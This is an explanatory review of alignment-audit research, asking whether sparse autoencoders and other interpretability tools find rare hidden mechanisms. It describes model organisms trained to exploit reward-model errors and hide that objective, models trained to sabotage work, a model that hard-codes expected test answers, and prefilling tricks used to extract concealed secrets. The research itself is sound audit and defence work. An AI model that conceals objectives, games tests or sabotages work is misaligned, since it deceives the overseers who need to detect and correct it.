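# Whether interpretability tools find the rare internal mechanisms that matter for audits

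## What an audit looks for and how tools look inside a model

An alignment audit is a systematic search of an AI model for tendencies its developers do not want, such as flattering users, pursuing a hidden goal or behaving well only when being tested. Auditors can question the model and can also use interpretability tools, which translate the numbers inside it into something a person can read. Researchers usually score these tools by how well they account for a model's internal activity on average, but an audit needs them to find the few mechanisms, perhaps only one, that make the model dangerous.

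Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model that shows how difficult an audit can be. They started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a freely available chat model. Their version answers ordinary questions competently, but it also remarks that July has 31.0 days, recommends films nobody asked about and adds population figures in brackets after the names of countries. Each habit alone looks like a glitch, but they share one cause. Developers often train a chat model against a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. The researchers taught their model a list of 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, trained it to exploit them, and then trained it to conceal that it was doing so. After that last step, an automated interrogator got almost no confessions, even though it had been told about the hidden objective.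 An investigator who hasn't been told must work out whether the model has a hidden objective, and what it is.

A black-box tool needs only the model's inputs and outputs, as when an investigator chats with the model. A white-box tool reads or changes the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, or its activations. A language model breaks text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. Much white-box work is based on the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, so an activation that extends further in that direction carries more of the concept. Researchers call such a direction a feature. Anyone with an account can chat with a commercial model, but normally only the developer and outsiders it approves can access the activations.

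### Auditing games and planted behaviours

When an audit finds nothing, there may have been nothing to find, or the auditor may have missed something. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes this problem with the question "Did our audit catch everything?" To check whether an auditor misses things, researchers usually test it on a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known unwanted behaviour. In an auditing game, one team builds the model organism, and investigators who don't know what the team planted try to find it. Each person can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and expert players are scarce. Anthropic therefore also uses investigator agents, which are language models given tools and instructions for auditing another model. These agents can repeat a game any number of times, starting afresh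 each time.

With many runs, researchers can measure a tool's uplift, which is how much more often investigators succeed with the tool than without it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran an agent 16 times on a model they had trained to be sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. With chat alone, the agent named the behaviour in 1 run. With a sparse autoencoder, a white-box tool described below, it did so in 8, an uplift of 44 percentage points. With a black-box method called prefilling, it did so in 15. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Here, a helper model supplied many different openings.

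An uplift figure means little unless we know what the investigator had to work with besides the tool. If good questions alone would have drawn out the behaviour, a gain that seems to come from looking inside the model may only reflect better questioning. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. They control for it by giving every investigator the same questions and the model's answers to them, so that only the tool's output differs.

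Researchers plant behaviours in two common ways. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on invented documents that describe the behaviour. For each behaviour in AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues generated 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which a fictitious model named PRISM-4 had shown it. The trained model then shows the behaviour when its instructions tell it that it is PRISM-4. Transcript distillation trains the model on conversations in which another model acts out the behaviour. The AuditBench team used 3,000 of these demonstrations and 3,000 ordinary conversations per behaviour, and trained only on the assistant's side of them. Models trained by either method often confessed when asked, which would have made the audits too easy, so the team trained them further not to confess.

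### How the main tools work

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a learned dictionary of features. It rewrites an activation x as a weighted sum of directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each d is a feature's direction, scaled to length one, and each f is the strength of that feature in this activation. Each strength is fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + cᵢ), so a feature is either off or has a positive strength. Training adjusts b, d, w and c to keep both the squared error of the reconstruction and a penalty small. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. *Position* (2025), a paper that recommends SAEs for finding unknown concepts, gives the reason for the penalty. A body of text covers many concepts, but any one sentence contains few, so a dictionary that can use only a few entries at a time tends to end up with entries for single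 concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and on average fewer than 300 features were active on a token. To learn what a feature stands for, a person or another model reads the passages where it is most active and writes a label.

The logit lens needs no training. A language model's last step is to multiply its final activation by a fixed matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation from a middle layer, as if the model had stopped there. A word that scores high in a middle layer but is missing from the answer is worth investigating, so Sheshadri and colleagues kept only the positions in a text where the middle-layer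 prediction differed from the final one by more than a set amount. The lens works less well in early layers, where the model represents things differently than in the final layer. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) also tests the Jacobian lens, a newer variant that corrects for this difference.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. The researcher first runs the model on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as an honest and a dishonest reply, and takes the average difference between the activations as a vector v. In later conversations, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the activations at one layer and compares the answers with the unsteered ones. This can test causation, because a direction that produces a behaviour when added is more than a correlate of that behaviour. Auditors also try to steer models towards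 candour, but this inherently risks false confessions. In AuditBench, models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they did not have.

Newer tools include activation oracles and natural language autoencoders. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into text and the text back into an activation. Model diffing compares the internals of two related models to find what training changed.

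### Three senses of "rare"

The mechanisms an audit looks for are often called rare, a word that covers at least three properties, each of which causes different problems.

A mechanism may rarely be active. Szablewski and colleagues describe a planted behaviour as a trigger plus a reaction. In one example, the model mentions submarines whenever the conversation turns to military matters. On prompts without the trigger, their models showed the reaction in 0.14% of answers on average, about one in 700, so an investigator could read a few hundred ordinary answers without seeing it. White-box tools may help because activations may contain a trace of the mechanism even when the answer doesn't, though a mechanism that is entirely inactive leaves no trace there.

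A mechanism may also be one of very few that matter, even if it is often active. The model that writes that July has 31.0 days readily exhibits its biases. When Sheshadri and colleagues applied an SAE to it, they found one feature that was active exactly where the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or by adding a needless decimal. Over their training prompts, this feature ranked among the 20 most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. It is hard to know which of those 20 features deserves attention.

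Finally, a tool may miss a concept that rarely appears in its training text. Templeton and colleagues checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had dedicated features in their SAEs, and found that this depended largely on how often the concept appeared in the training text. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features (those active at least once in a large sample). The largest SAE had about 12 million live features. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with roughly a billion live features to have an even chance. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

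A behaviour can be common in a model but rare in the data used to train an interpretability tool. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs of the same size on one small chat model, one with web text and the other with chat logs. They then tried to reconstruct the model's refusal direction, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 features to reconstruct that direction better than a single feature from the chat SAE did. Chat models routinely refuse harmful requests, but such requests are scarce in web text. The SAEs differed much less on the usual quality score. On chat data, the web-text SAE reproduced 75% of the variation in activations and the chat SAE reproduced 81%. The study covered one small model with one SAE per dataset, so the exact ratio should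 not carry much weight.

A dangerous behaviour need not have its own feature. Templeton and colleagues give a harmless example in which a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together pick out New York City. OpenAI trained an SAE on the base model underlying GPT-4o, before chat training, and used it to study what later fine-tuning had changed. It found a "misaligned persona" feature, even though the SAE was trained on the model before that fine-tuning.

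Refusal seems to work in a similar way. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that base models already show the refusal direction on harmful prompts, before any safety training. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) took 64 features from a base model's SAE that were active on harmful requests in the chat version. When they removed the combined direction of these features from the chat model, the share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from nearly all to about a tenth. Only 5 of the 64 were also among the features most active on harmful prompts in the base model, so training had changed when existing features activate. This account is incomplete, because the combined direction only partly matched the true refusal direction (a cosine similarity of 0.51, where 1 is a perfect match). Base SAEs also don't always work on chat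 models. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) notes that for one model, Gemma v1 2B, the base SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. Still, an auditor who searches only for new features may miss a dangerous combination of existing ones.

### Where a search can fail

When investigators miss a planted behaviour, the person who planted it can review the record to see where the search failed. Nobody can do this in a real audit, where every kind of failure produces the same report of no findings.

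The mechanism may be *missing* from what the tool can show. The web-text SAE had no compact way to express refusal, so reading its output more carefully would not have revealed one. More data of the same kind does not always help. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, training for reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them. A mechanism is also missing if it stays off on every prompt the investigator tries, even if the dictionary has an entry for it. Finding the mechanism in these cases requires a different tool or different prompts. For instance, *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised SAEs for rare concepts in a particular domain.

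A tool's output can also contain the mechanism but leave it *buried* among other results. The SAE tool in AuditBench takes the 50 strongest features at every token of 50 prompts. With 20-token prompts, that makes 50,000 entries, and Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output before an agent could use it. Black-box evidence can get buried too. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts and nearly always flagged sabotage correctly in individual transcripts. But its overall report identified only one saboteur, because the evidence "got lost when aggregating over thousands of transcripts". A human found the other two by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The benign models misbehaved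 more than Anthropic's released models do, and if they had misbehaved less, the averages would have been enough to identify the saboteurs.

The last possibility is that the investigator sees the evidence but misreads it. One AuditBench model, given a programming problem with no solution, writes the expected test answers into its code and presents the result as complete. The SAE surfaced a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never tried an impossible problem, which would have exposed the behavior. Another model grew increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. Agents had summaries that described this directly, but they mistook it for sycophancy.

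An investigator could also have overlooked the feature that tracked the exploited biases in the Llama model. In the original Llama, it is active mainly on chemistry and other technical text, including some machine learning, so an investigator who relied on its usual label might well have dismissed it. Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and they leave open whether finding the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

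## How explanations are scored and why rare mechanisms hardly affect the score

Most scores for SAEs are averages over tokens or features. A mechanism active on one token in a million accounts for about a millionth of an average over tokens, so an SAE that lacks it can score as well as one that has it.

### Reconstruction error and explained variance

To test an SAE's reconstructions, researchers run the model on a body of text, record the activation x at one layer for every token, and pass it through the SAE to get a reconstruction x̂. The mean squared error is the average of ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the two. Activations are larger in some models and layers than in others, so researchers compare this error with that of a trivial guess, which gives the average activation x̄ for every token:

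explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) ÷ (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

An SAE's explained variance is 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 if it rebuilds activations perfectly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.85 for a common SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Developers also use explained variance to score natural language autoencoders, though a text can help rebuild an activation without being true.

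Another test replaces the activation with its reconstruction as the model runs, then compares the next-token predictions with the original ones. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a new way of training SAEs, uses a scale on which 1 means that the predictions do not change and 0 means that they are as far off as when the whole activation is set to zero. Its SAEs scored about 0.96 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.99 on the larger Qwen3-8B. These scores are close to 1 partly because a model with one layer wiped out predicts very badly, which makes the zero point very low.

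### Scoring the descriptions of features

An SAE can reconstruct activations well with features that nobody understands. To test whether a feature can be understood, researchers use a procedure from 2023 in which one language model describes the feature and another uses the description to predict where the feature is active.

Jin and colleagues ran each SAE on two million tokens of text and sampled 128 features. For each feature, an explainer model received 15 passages with the active words marked and generated a one-sentence description of what they had in common. For one feature, the passages included a "circular cross section" and a "round, red, or pink skin bump", and the explainer described the feature as firing on words for round or circular shapes. A judge model then received the description and 15 new passages, and predicted which ones would activate the feature. The new passages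 for this feature mentioned a watch with a circular bezel, but also the eleventh round of a competition. A feature's score is the share of correct predictions, and an SAE's score is the average over its sampled features. Most of the SAEs scored between 0.91 and 0.95, and the judge, GPT-5-mini, agreed with human annotators on 97% of predictions.

The score depends on how researchers choose the test passages. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing neither. The judge then has no positive cases, so a description that mentions only Socrates scores as well as a complete one.

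Korznikov and colleagues avoid this by testing each feature on 50 passages where it is active and 50 where it is not. This tests rare features as thoroughly as common ones, but it makes the description look more useful for searching than it is. Suppose the judge recognises 90% of the active passages and wrongly picks 5% of the inactive ones, for a score of 0.925. If the feature is active in one passage in 10,000, an auditor who searched ordinary text with this description would get more than 500 false alarms for every real case found.

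A description score is also weak evidence of whether a feature matters. Enkhbayar (2025) points out in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* that the score measures the quality of the explanation and cannot distinguish a genuine feature from a spurious pattern. A mechanism with no corresponding feature gets no score, because there is nothing to describe.

### SAEBench

Many papers now report results from SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark suite that combines such tests. Zhang and Wang count eight metrics in four categories: reconstruction, interpretability, concept detection and disentanglement. Interpretability here means the description score.

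For concept detection, researchers find the feature or few features that best separate texts containing a concept from texts without it, then measure how accurately they classify new texts. Korznikov and colleagues used professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics, all common in ordinary text. Disentanglement tests check whether editing features can change one fact without changing others. In one example, researchers transfer feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

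*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) summarises SAEBench's findings so far. Larger SAEs reconstruct activations better, but their results on practical tasks often level off or get worse. When labelled examples are available, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations often does as well as SAE features or better. This comparison matters less for an audit, because an undiscovered mechanism has no labelled examples. SAEs are most useful for discovering structure without labels, but concept-detection tests only cover concepts that researchers can already name.

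### The arithmetic of rarity

In a dictionary of one million features with a mean description score of 0.80, ten features might matter for an audit. If all ten scored 0 instead of 0.80, the mean would fall by 10 × 0.80 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.000008. When Jin and colleagues trained the same SAE design five times, the 95% confidence interval of its description score was about ±0.01, a margin more than a thousand times that fall. Researchers also score only a sample of features, and a random sample of 128 would include at least one of the ten about once in 800 tries. They may also exclude the rarest features from scoring, as Korznikov and colleagues did by treating features that fired on fewer than one token in a million as dead.

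Reconstruction error is equally insensitive to rare mechanisms. Suppose an SAE lacks a feature that fires on a fraction p of tokens and adds a vector of squared length a² when it does. The omission affects the reconstruction only on those tokens. If the feature is independent of everything else in the activation, leaving it out adds at most about p·a² to the mean squared error, and less if other features make up part of the vector. For a feature that fires on one token in 100,000, with an a² equal to a tenth of the total variance, explained variance falls by at most about 0.00001 × 0.1, or one millionth. An SAE with an explained variance of 0.85 leaves 0.15 unexplained, which is 150,000 times as much.

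Auditors also need a lot of text to see a rare feature fire even once. If a feature fires on a fraction p of tokens, the chance of seeing no firing in n tokens is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. For a feature that fires on one token in a million, auditors need about three million tokens for a 95% chance of seeing at least one firing. Real text usually requires more because firings cluster. For example, a document about Socrates mentions him many times, but most documents never mention him. Describing a feature takes more than one firing. In the two million tokens that Jin and colleagues used, a feature has to fire about once every 130,000 tokens to supply the explainer with 15 separate passages.

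Averages over a model's behaviour have the same weakness, as when an automated auditor's summary of 2,100 transcripts missed two of three saboteurs.

Weighting features differently does not necessarily help an audit. Zhang and Wang object to averages that count all features equally, because a few features supply a disproportionate share of the activation. In the SAEs they examined, which had between 4,000 and 128,000 features, the ten that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input. They argue that the features with the largest share should count for more, and they found that these were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. Their weighting suits someone who wants to trace most of a model's computation, but it would be worse than a plain average for an audit, because a feature that fires on one token in a million would count for even less.

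Rules for choosing which features to examine can exclude rare ones. Before running any tests, Enkhbayar kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation out of 32,768, and acknowledged that this may miss rare but important ones. To choose a small core of features to reuse in new SAEs, Martin-Linares and Ling ranked features by the 99th percentile of their effect on the model's prediction error over a sample of tokens. A feature that fires on fewer than 1% of those tokens therefore scores zero.

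### Which concepts get a feature

Training an SAE also minimises an average error, and the dictionary has a limited number of entries. An entry that removes 0.1 units of squared error on 1% of tokens lowers the average by 0.001, while one that removes 50 units on one token in 100,000 lowers it by only 0.0005. Training therefore tends to produce entries that make small improvements on common cases.

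In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, rarer concepts were less likely to have a feature, whatever the SAE's size. The smallest SAE had one feature for San Francisco and the largest had eleven finer ones, yet even in the largest the researchers found no feature for many London boroughs. The SAEs were trained on text much like the model's own training text, so a rare concept might lack a feature either because it seldom appeared in the SAE's training text or because the model had not learned to represent it clearly.

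Korznikov and colleagues removed that uncertainty by building artificial activations from 3,200 known features. The most common feature fired in about one sample in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAE designs they tested reached an explained variance of about 0.71. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all from the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation, recovered 43%. The frequencies help explain how an SAE can score well while missing most features. Under the distribution they chose, the rarer half of the features accounts for only about 0.7% of all firings, so an SAE could miss all 1,600 and lose less than 0.01 of explained variance.

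Rarity is not the only cause. When the researchers made all features equally frequent, the same three designs still recovered almost none of them, at an explained variance of about 0.67. TopK recovered 99.9% in that test, so its drop to 43% when frequencies were uneven is the clearest evidence that uneven frequencies reduce recovery.

Dictionary size can also be misleading, because some entries are dead, meaning they never fire. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) reports a similar test on artificial data. When the true features were unrelated, the SAE designs had similar explained variance, but TopK left some entries dead while the paper's new design left none. When the true features overlapped heavily, over 95% of TopK's entries were dead at typical settings, against about 41% for the new design. The new design may have a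 drawback for audits, because it penalises features more heavily when their average activation is low, as it is for rare features.

Another way to check coverage is to start from concepts that people have labelled. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for models that process images in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. One of their datasets labels photographs of birds with 312 attributes. For each attribute, they looked for the small group of SAE features whose firing best matched the labels. Very few of the birds have purple underparts, and none of the four images that most strongly activated the features matched to this attribute showed it. The researchers attribute this to a lack of training examples. This is one example from an SAE with only 256 entries, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

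Klotz and colleagues average their score over attributes, so purple underparts make up 1/312 of the score however few birds have them. This works much better for rare concepts than averaging over tokens, but only if the concepts are on the list, which won't include a hidden mechanism. Their results also suggest that larger SAEs are not a simple remedy. On photographs of everyday scenes, larger SAEs matched the labels better, but beyond a certain size most designs responded less reliably when the researchers removed one object from a picture.

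*Decoding Dark Matter* proposes specialised SAEs, which change the training text instead of enlarging the dictionary. If an auditor can collect text in which a one-in-a-billion concept occurs once in 10,000 tokens, about 10,000 live features might be enough by Templeton and colleagues' rule, instead of a billion. The chat-log SAE captured refusal much more compactly than its web-text counterpart, which suggests that the right data can make a large difference. But the auditor has to know which text to collect, so a specialised SAE is better suited to following up a suspicion, say about biological weapons, than to finding a problem nobody has thought of.

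### Feature absorption

A feature for a concept can fail to fire in some of the cases it should cover. In feature absorption, this happens because a more specific feature takes over some of the general feature's cases. For instance, a feature for words that start with S may stay off for "short" because the feature for "short" already includes information about its first letter.

The sparsity penalty encourages this merging. Suppose representing "short" takes a strength of 3 in the "starts with S" direction and a strength of 4 in a direction at right angles to it. Two separate features incur a penalty proportional to 3 + 4 = 7. A single feature along the combined vector gives the same reconstruction with a strength of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Jin and colleagues prove that the usual penalty always favours merging in this way when the reconstruction is equally good. Designs that limit the number of active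 features also favour merging, since one feature takes up one place instead of two.

An auditor who watches a general deception feature could miss a kind of deception that has its own feature. The description score does little to reveal this gap, because the general feature still fires on text that fits its description.

Researchers usually measure absorption with first letters, because they know the right answer for every word. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the procedure. A simple classifier finds the direction in the activations that indicates a given letter, and the researchers pick the SAE features that best predict that letter. Where those features supply less of the direction than the activation contains, the researchers measure how much comes from other features. Jin and colleagues compared four designs on Gemma-2-2B,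 averaging over five training runs:

| SAE design | Predictions preserved (1 = unchanged) | Description score | Absorption (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.962 | 0.931 | 0.191 |
| OrtSAE | 0.962 | 0.930 | 0.082 |
| C2R | 0.963 | 0.931 | 0.066 |
| Matryoshka | 0.960 | 0.931 | 0.036 |

BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, had five times as much absorption as Matryoshka, which trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. The two methods had the same description score, and their scores for preserving predictions differed by 0.002.

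Jin and colleagues found no sign that absorption affects rare features most. Across the 26 first-letter features in a BatchTopK SAE, the correlation between frequency and absorption was +0.30, which was not statistically significant. The rank correlation was +0.40 and just reached significance, so if anything the common letters were absorbed more. The absorption rates for Q, J and X were all below 0.1. A possible reason is that absorption requires a specific concept common enough to have its own feature, and few words beginning with Q are that common.

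This result suggests that not every defect of SAEs is worst for rare concepts, although it comes from 26 letters and one SAE. Words beginning with Q are also far more common than many triggers an auditor might worry about, and the test covers only concepts that have a feature. For a very rare mechanism, the greater risk is probably that it has no feature at all.

### What average scores are good for

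Average scores take little compute. Jin and colleagues ran all their metrics on an SAE in about one hour on a single graphics processor. An auditing game requires a model organism and many attempts by investigators, so researchers cannot run one for every SAE they train.

The scores also expose some broken tools. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with one component fixed at random values. Explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 with random feature directions, and to 0.60 with random rules for when features fire. Using several scores together exposes more problems. When Jin and colleagues removed one component of their method, the score for preserving predictions dropped from 0.963 to 0.844, but the description score rose to 0.987, the highest in that comparison, so choosing by descriptions alone would have favored the damaged version.

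The metrics can miss subtler faults. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs whose feature directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. These SAEs scored nearly as well as ordinary ones on explained variance (0.79 against 0.85), descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and concept detection (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). The researchers conclude that current metrics cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. These SAEs could still have learned a good deal, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature unrelated to that point. But even completely random directions matched trained ones on concept detection at one setting, where both scored 0.70, so a good concept-detection score is weak evidence that the tool is sound.

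The best argument for using average scores in an audit is that an SAE that reconstructs ordinary text badly probably lacks the rare feature, because training tends to capture common concepts first. Specialised SAEs are an exception and need testing on text from their own domain. A high score doesn't show that an SAE contains rare features, since TopK recovered about five times as many of the artificial features as the other designs with the same explained variance. An auditor can reasonably reject an SAE for a low score, but needs a test with a known rare mechanism before trusting one with a high score.

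## Audits of a model trained to exploit its reward model

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, to exploit errors that reward models supposedly make and to hide that it was doing so (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). The Llama model that writes that July has 31.0 days is a later replica of this model. Four teams of people and two generations of investigator agents have audited the Haiku version, so there are results for SAEs, natural language autoencoders, questioning and plain text search on the same model.

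### Fifty-two habits with one cause

The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. On their list, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish, and to Python code with variables in camelCase, although the convention is snake_case. They give lower scores to answers that tell users to see a doctor. A language model then wrote documents about these errors in the form of paper abstracts, company memos, chat logs and webinar transcripts. In one document, a food blogger tries chocolate in fusion cooking after reading about a University of Oxford study. The documents describe this study, which is also invented, as the first to catalogue the errors.

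After training on these documents, the model could describe the errors but exploited them no more than ordinary Haiku did. The researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of the 52 errors, first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward signal that imitated a reward model with those 47 errors. One of the 47 is that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour, so this training also rewarded concealment. The researchers added hostile questions to the reinforcement learning to strengthen the concealment.

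The researchers held back the other five errors from the exploitation training to check whether the model had learned more than 47 separate habits. The model had only read about these five, but its rate of exploiting them also rose. In a further test, the researchers put several news articles in the prompt, one of which reported a new finding that reward models favour code blocks, and asked about a different article on solar panels. The model put part of its answer in a needless code block. To check whether it was simply suggestible, they repeated the test with articles about the preferences of four other groups, such as mathematicians. The model followed the supposed preferences of reward models more often than those of the other groups, and this difference was near zero before the exploitation training. Versions that had never seen the invented documents showed much less of this behaviour.

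An auditor who catalogued all 52 habits could still conclude that the developers had trained each one directly.

### The human game

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what Marks and colleagues had planted. Three of them received the weights and the training data, which consisted of 4.5 million sequences of pretraining text, about 70,000 example conversations and about 10,000 conversations from reinforcement learning. Only about 450 of the pretraining sequences (0.01%) contained planted documents. The fourth team, all from outside Anthropic, could only prompt the model and read its answers.

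To win, a team had to trace one odd behaviour (ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself) to the reward-model errors, and then name more than 90% of them. The model would list all 52 errors when asked directly about the Oxford study, so the hard part was noticing that it had learned about such errors at all.

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Hours with someone at work | Total researcher-hours |
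|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | An SAE feature for reward-model errors | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | Odd behaviours and prefilling, then an SAE feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, data, no SAEs | Prefilling, then a keyword search of the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts and answers only | Did not find the objective | over 14 | over 70 |

Team 1 succeeded because one researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at the features active on the full stop. A feature almost 200 places down the list activated most strongly on text from the planted documents. Marks and colleagues note that looking at the word "behaviors" instead would have been much quicker.

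Team 2 began by chatting with the model and noticed that it would break off to recommend a film. The team found a feature active at these abrupt turns, then examined features with similar directions. One of these led the team to training examples containing a tag for a hidden scratchpad, which the researchers had forgotten to remove from 44 of the 70,000 conversations. The team used that tag as a prefill and drew out more habits. It then put the habits it had found into one prompt, and the eighth most active feature on that prompt was one for reward-model errors.

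Team 3 used no SAEs. It made up a scratchpad tag and started the model's answers with a note that the model should remember not to mention something. Reward models and an Oxford study kept coming up across hundreds of completions. The team found the planted documents slightly sooner by coincidence, because the model that wrote them reused a few invented names and the team searched the data for one of these, Carlos Mendoza. The team's discussions show that it was about to search for "reward model" anyway.

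Team 4 found fewer than 15% of the behaviours. The model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average, but the team could not tell which of many possible causes explained the rating. The training data would have helped, because it shows that the model was not given examples of every behaviour.

These times are a poor guide to which tool is best. Marks and colleagues had planned a single team with SAEs, but they split it after one auditor in New York solved the game in 90 minutes, before most of the team in California had woken up. That auditor became Team 1 and everyone else became Team 2, so the 90 minutes is the fastest result from a larger group. The rest of that group needed 31 researcher-hours, while the team without SAEs needed 10. Unlike the three winning teams, the losing team lacked the training data, but it also had different members and no access to the weights.

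### What questioning alone could reveal

After the game, Marks and colleagues measured how often various black-box methods exposed the secret. Team 3's prefill worked well although the model had been trained against similar attacks. With it, 11% of answers mentioned reward models or the training method that uses them, and 16% described specific habits. They also let the model write the user's side of a conversation, since the secrecy training had covered only the assistant's side. The model revealed the errors in 1.2% of conversations when writing as the user, compared with 0.2% when writing as the assistant. When it completed a third-person text about an assistant with strange behaviours, it revealed them in 11.4% of cases. Adding random noise to the activations also made the model reveal the secret more often, but never in more than 1% of answers.

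These leaks depend on how the researchers built the model. Its recent training data included many documents that stated the secret outright, and it mentioned reward-model errors in 2.4% of the texts it wrote from an empty prompt. In the open replication, Sheshadri and colleagues used a longer chain of hostile questioning to train the Llama model to keep its secret. After this training, the simulated user and the third-person text revealed almost nothing, although both methods had worked on the same model beforehand. A modest amount of extra training can therefore remove much of the black-box signal.

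### Whether the SAE was reading the model or its training data

The SAE feature that appeared to lead Team 1 to information hidden in Haiku might have responded only to text about AI systems behaving oddly. Marks and colleagues later tried to find the same documents by semantic search, which turns a query and each document into a list of numbers and ranks the documents by how close they are to the query. They used a small open model unconnected to Haiku. With Team 1's sentence as the query, a planted document ranked 20th in a collection where one in 10,000 was planted. The search did not use Haiku, so it cannot have revealed anything hidden in that model.

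Other prompts separate the two explanations. In one, a user asks what wedding rings are made of, and the model's answer includes gold's atomic number. The wording has nothing to do with reward models, and semantic search usually fails on examples like this. Yet when Marks and colleagues summed feature strengths over the whole exchange, a feature for reward-model errors ranked 18th out of a million. They also checked which features were active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, across 100 ordinary questions. Only 83 features were active there more than 90% of the time, and two of them concerned reward-model errors. The link between an atomic number and an invented Oxford study must come from the model itself, so these results are good evidence that the SAE was detecting something inside it. They are weaker evidence that an auditor would have found it, because the researchers knew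 which features they wanted and thought of checking the marker only after seeing one of those features there.

Even when an SAE represents the model's activations accurately, auditors need a collection of text to interpret its features, and in this auditing game that text included the planted documents.

In July 2025, Anthropic gave the auditing game to an investigator agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools. The agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one win 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), so pooling did about as well as four separate attempts with a perfect judge picking the winner. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, which may have inflated both figures.

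Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that these agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the target's own data, including the planted documents, but failed with one trained on text that lacked them. They worry that the SAE may have served as an elaborate search engine for incriminating data, or that SAEs may be unable to represent concepts missing or scarce in their training text.

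The wedding-ring example suggests that the search-engine account is not a full explanation. The scarcity explanation fits better with what is known about dictionary size. By the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a million-feature SAE has about an even chance of having a feature for a concept that appears once in a million tokens. Planted documents made up 100 of every million sequences in the game's data, so a feature for them is likely. The Oxford study never appears in text without those documents.

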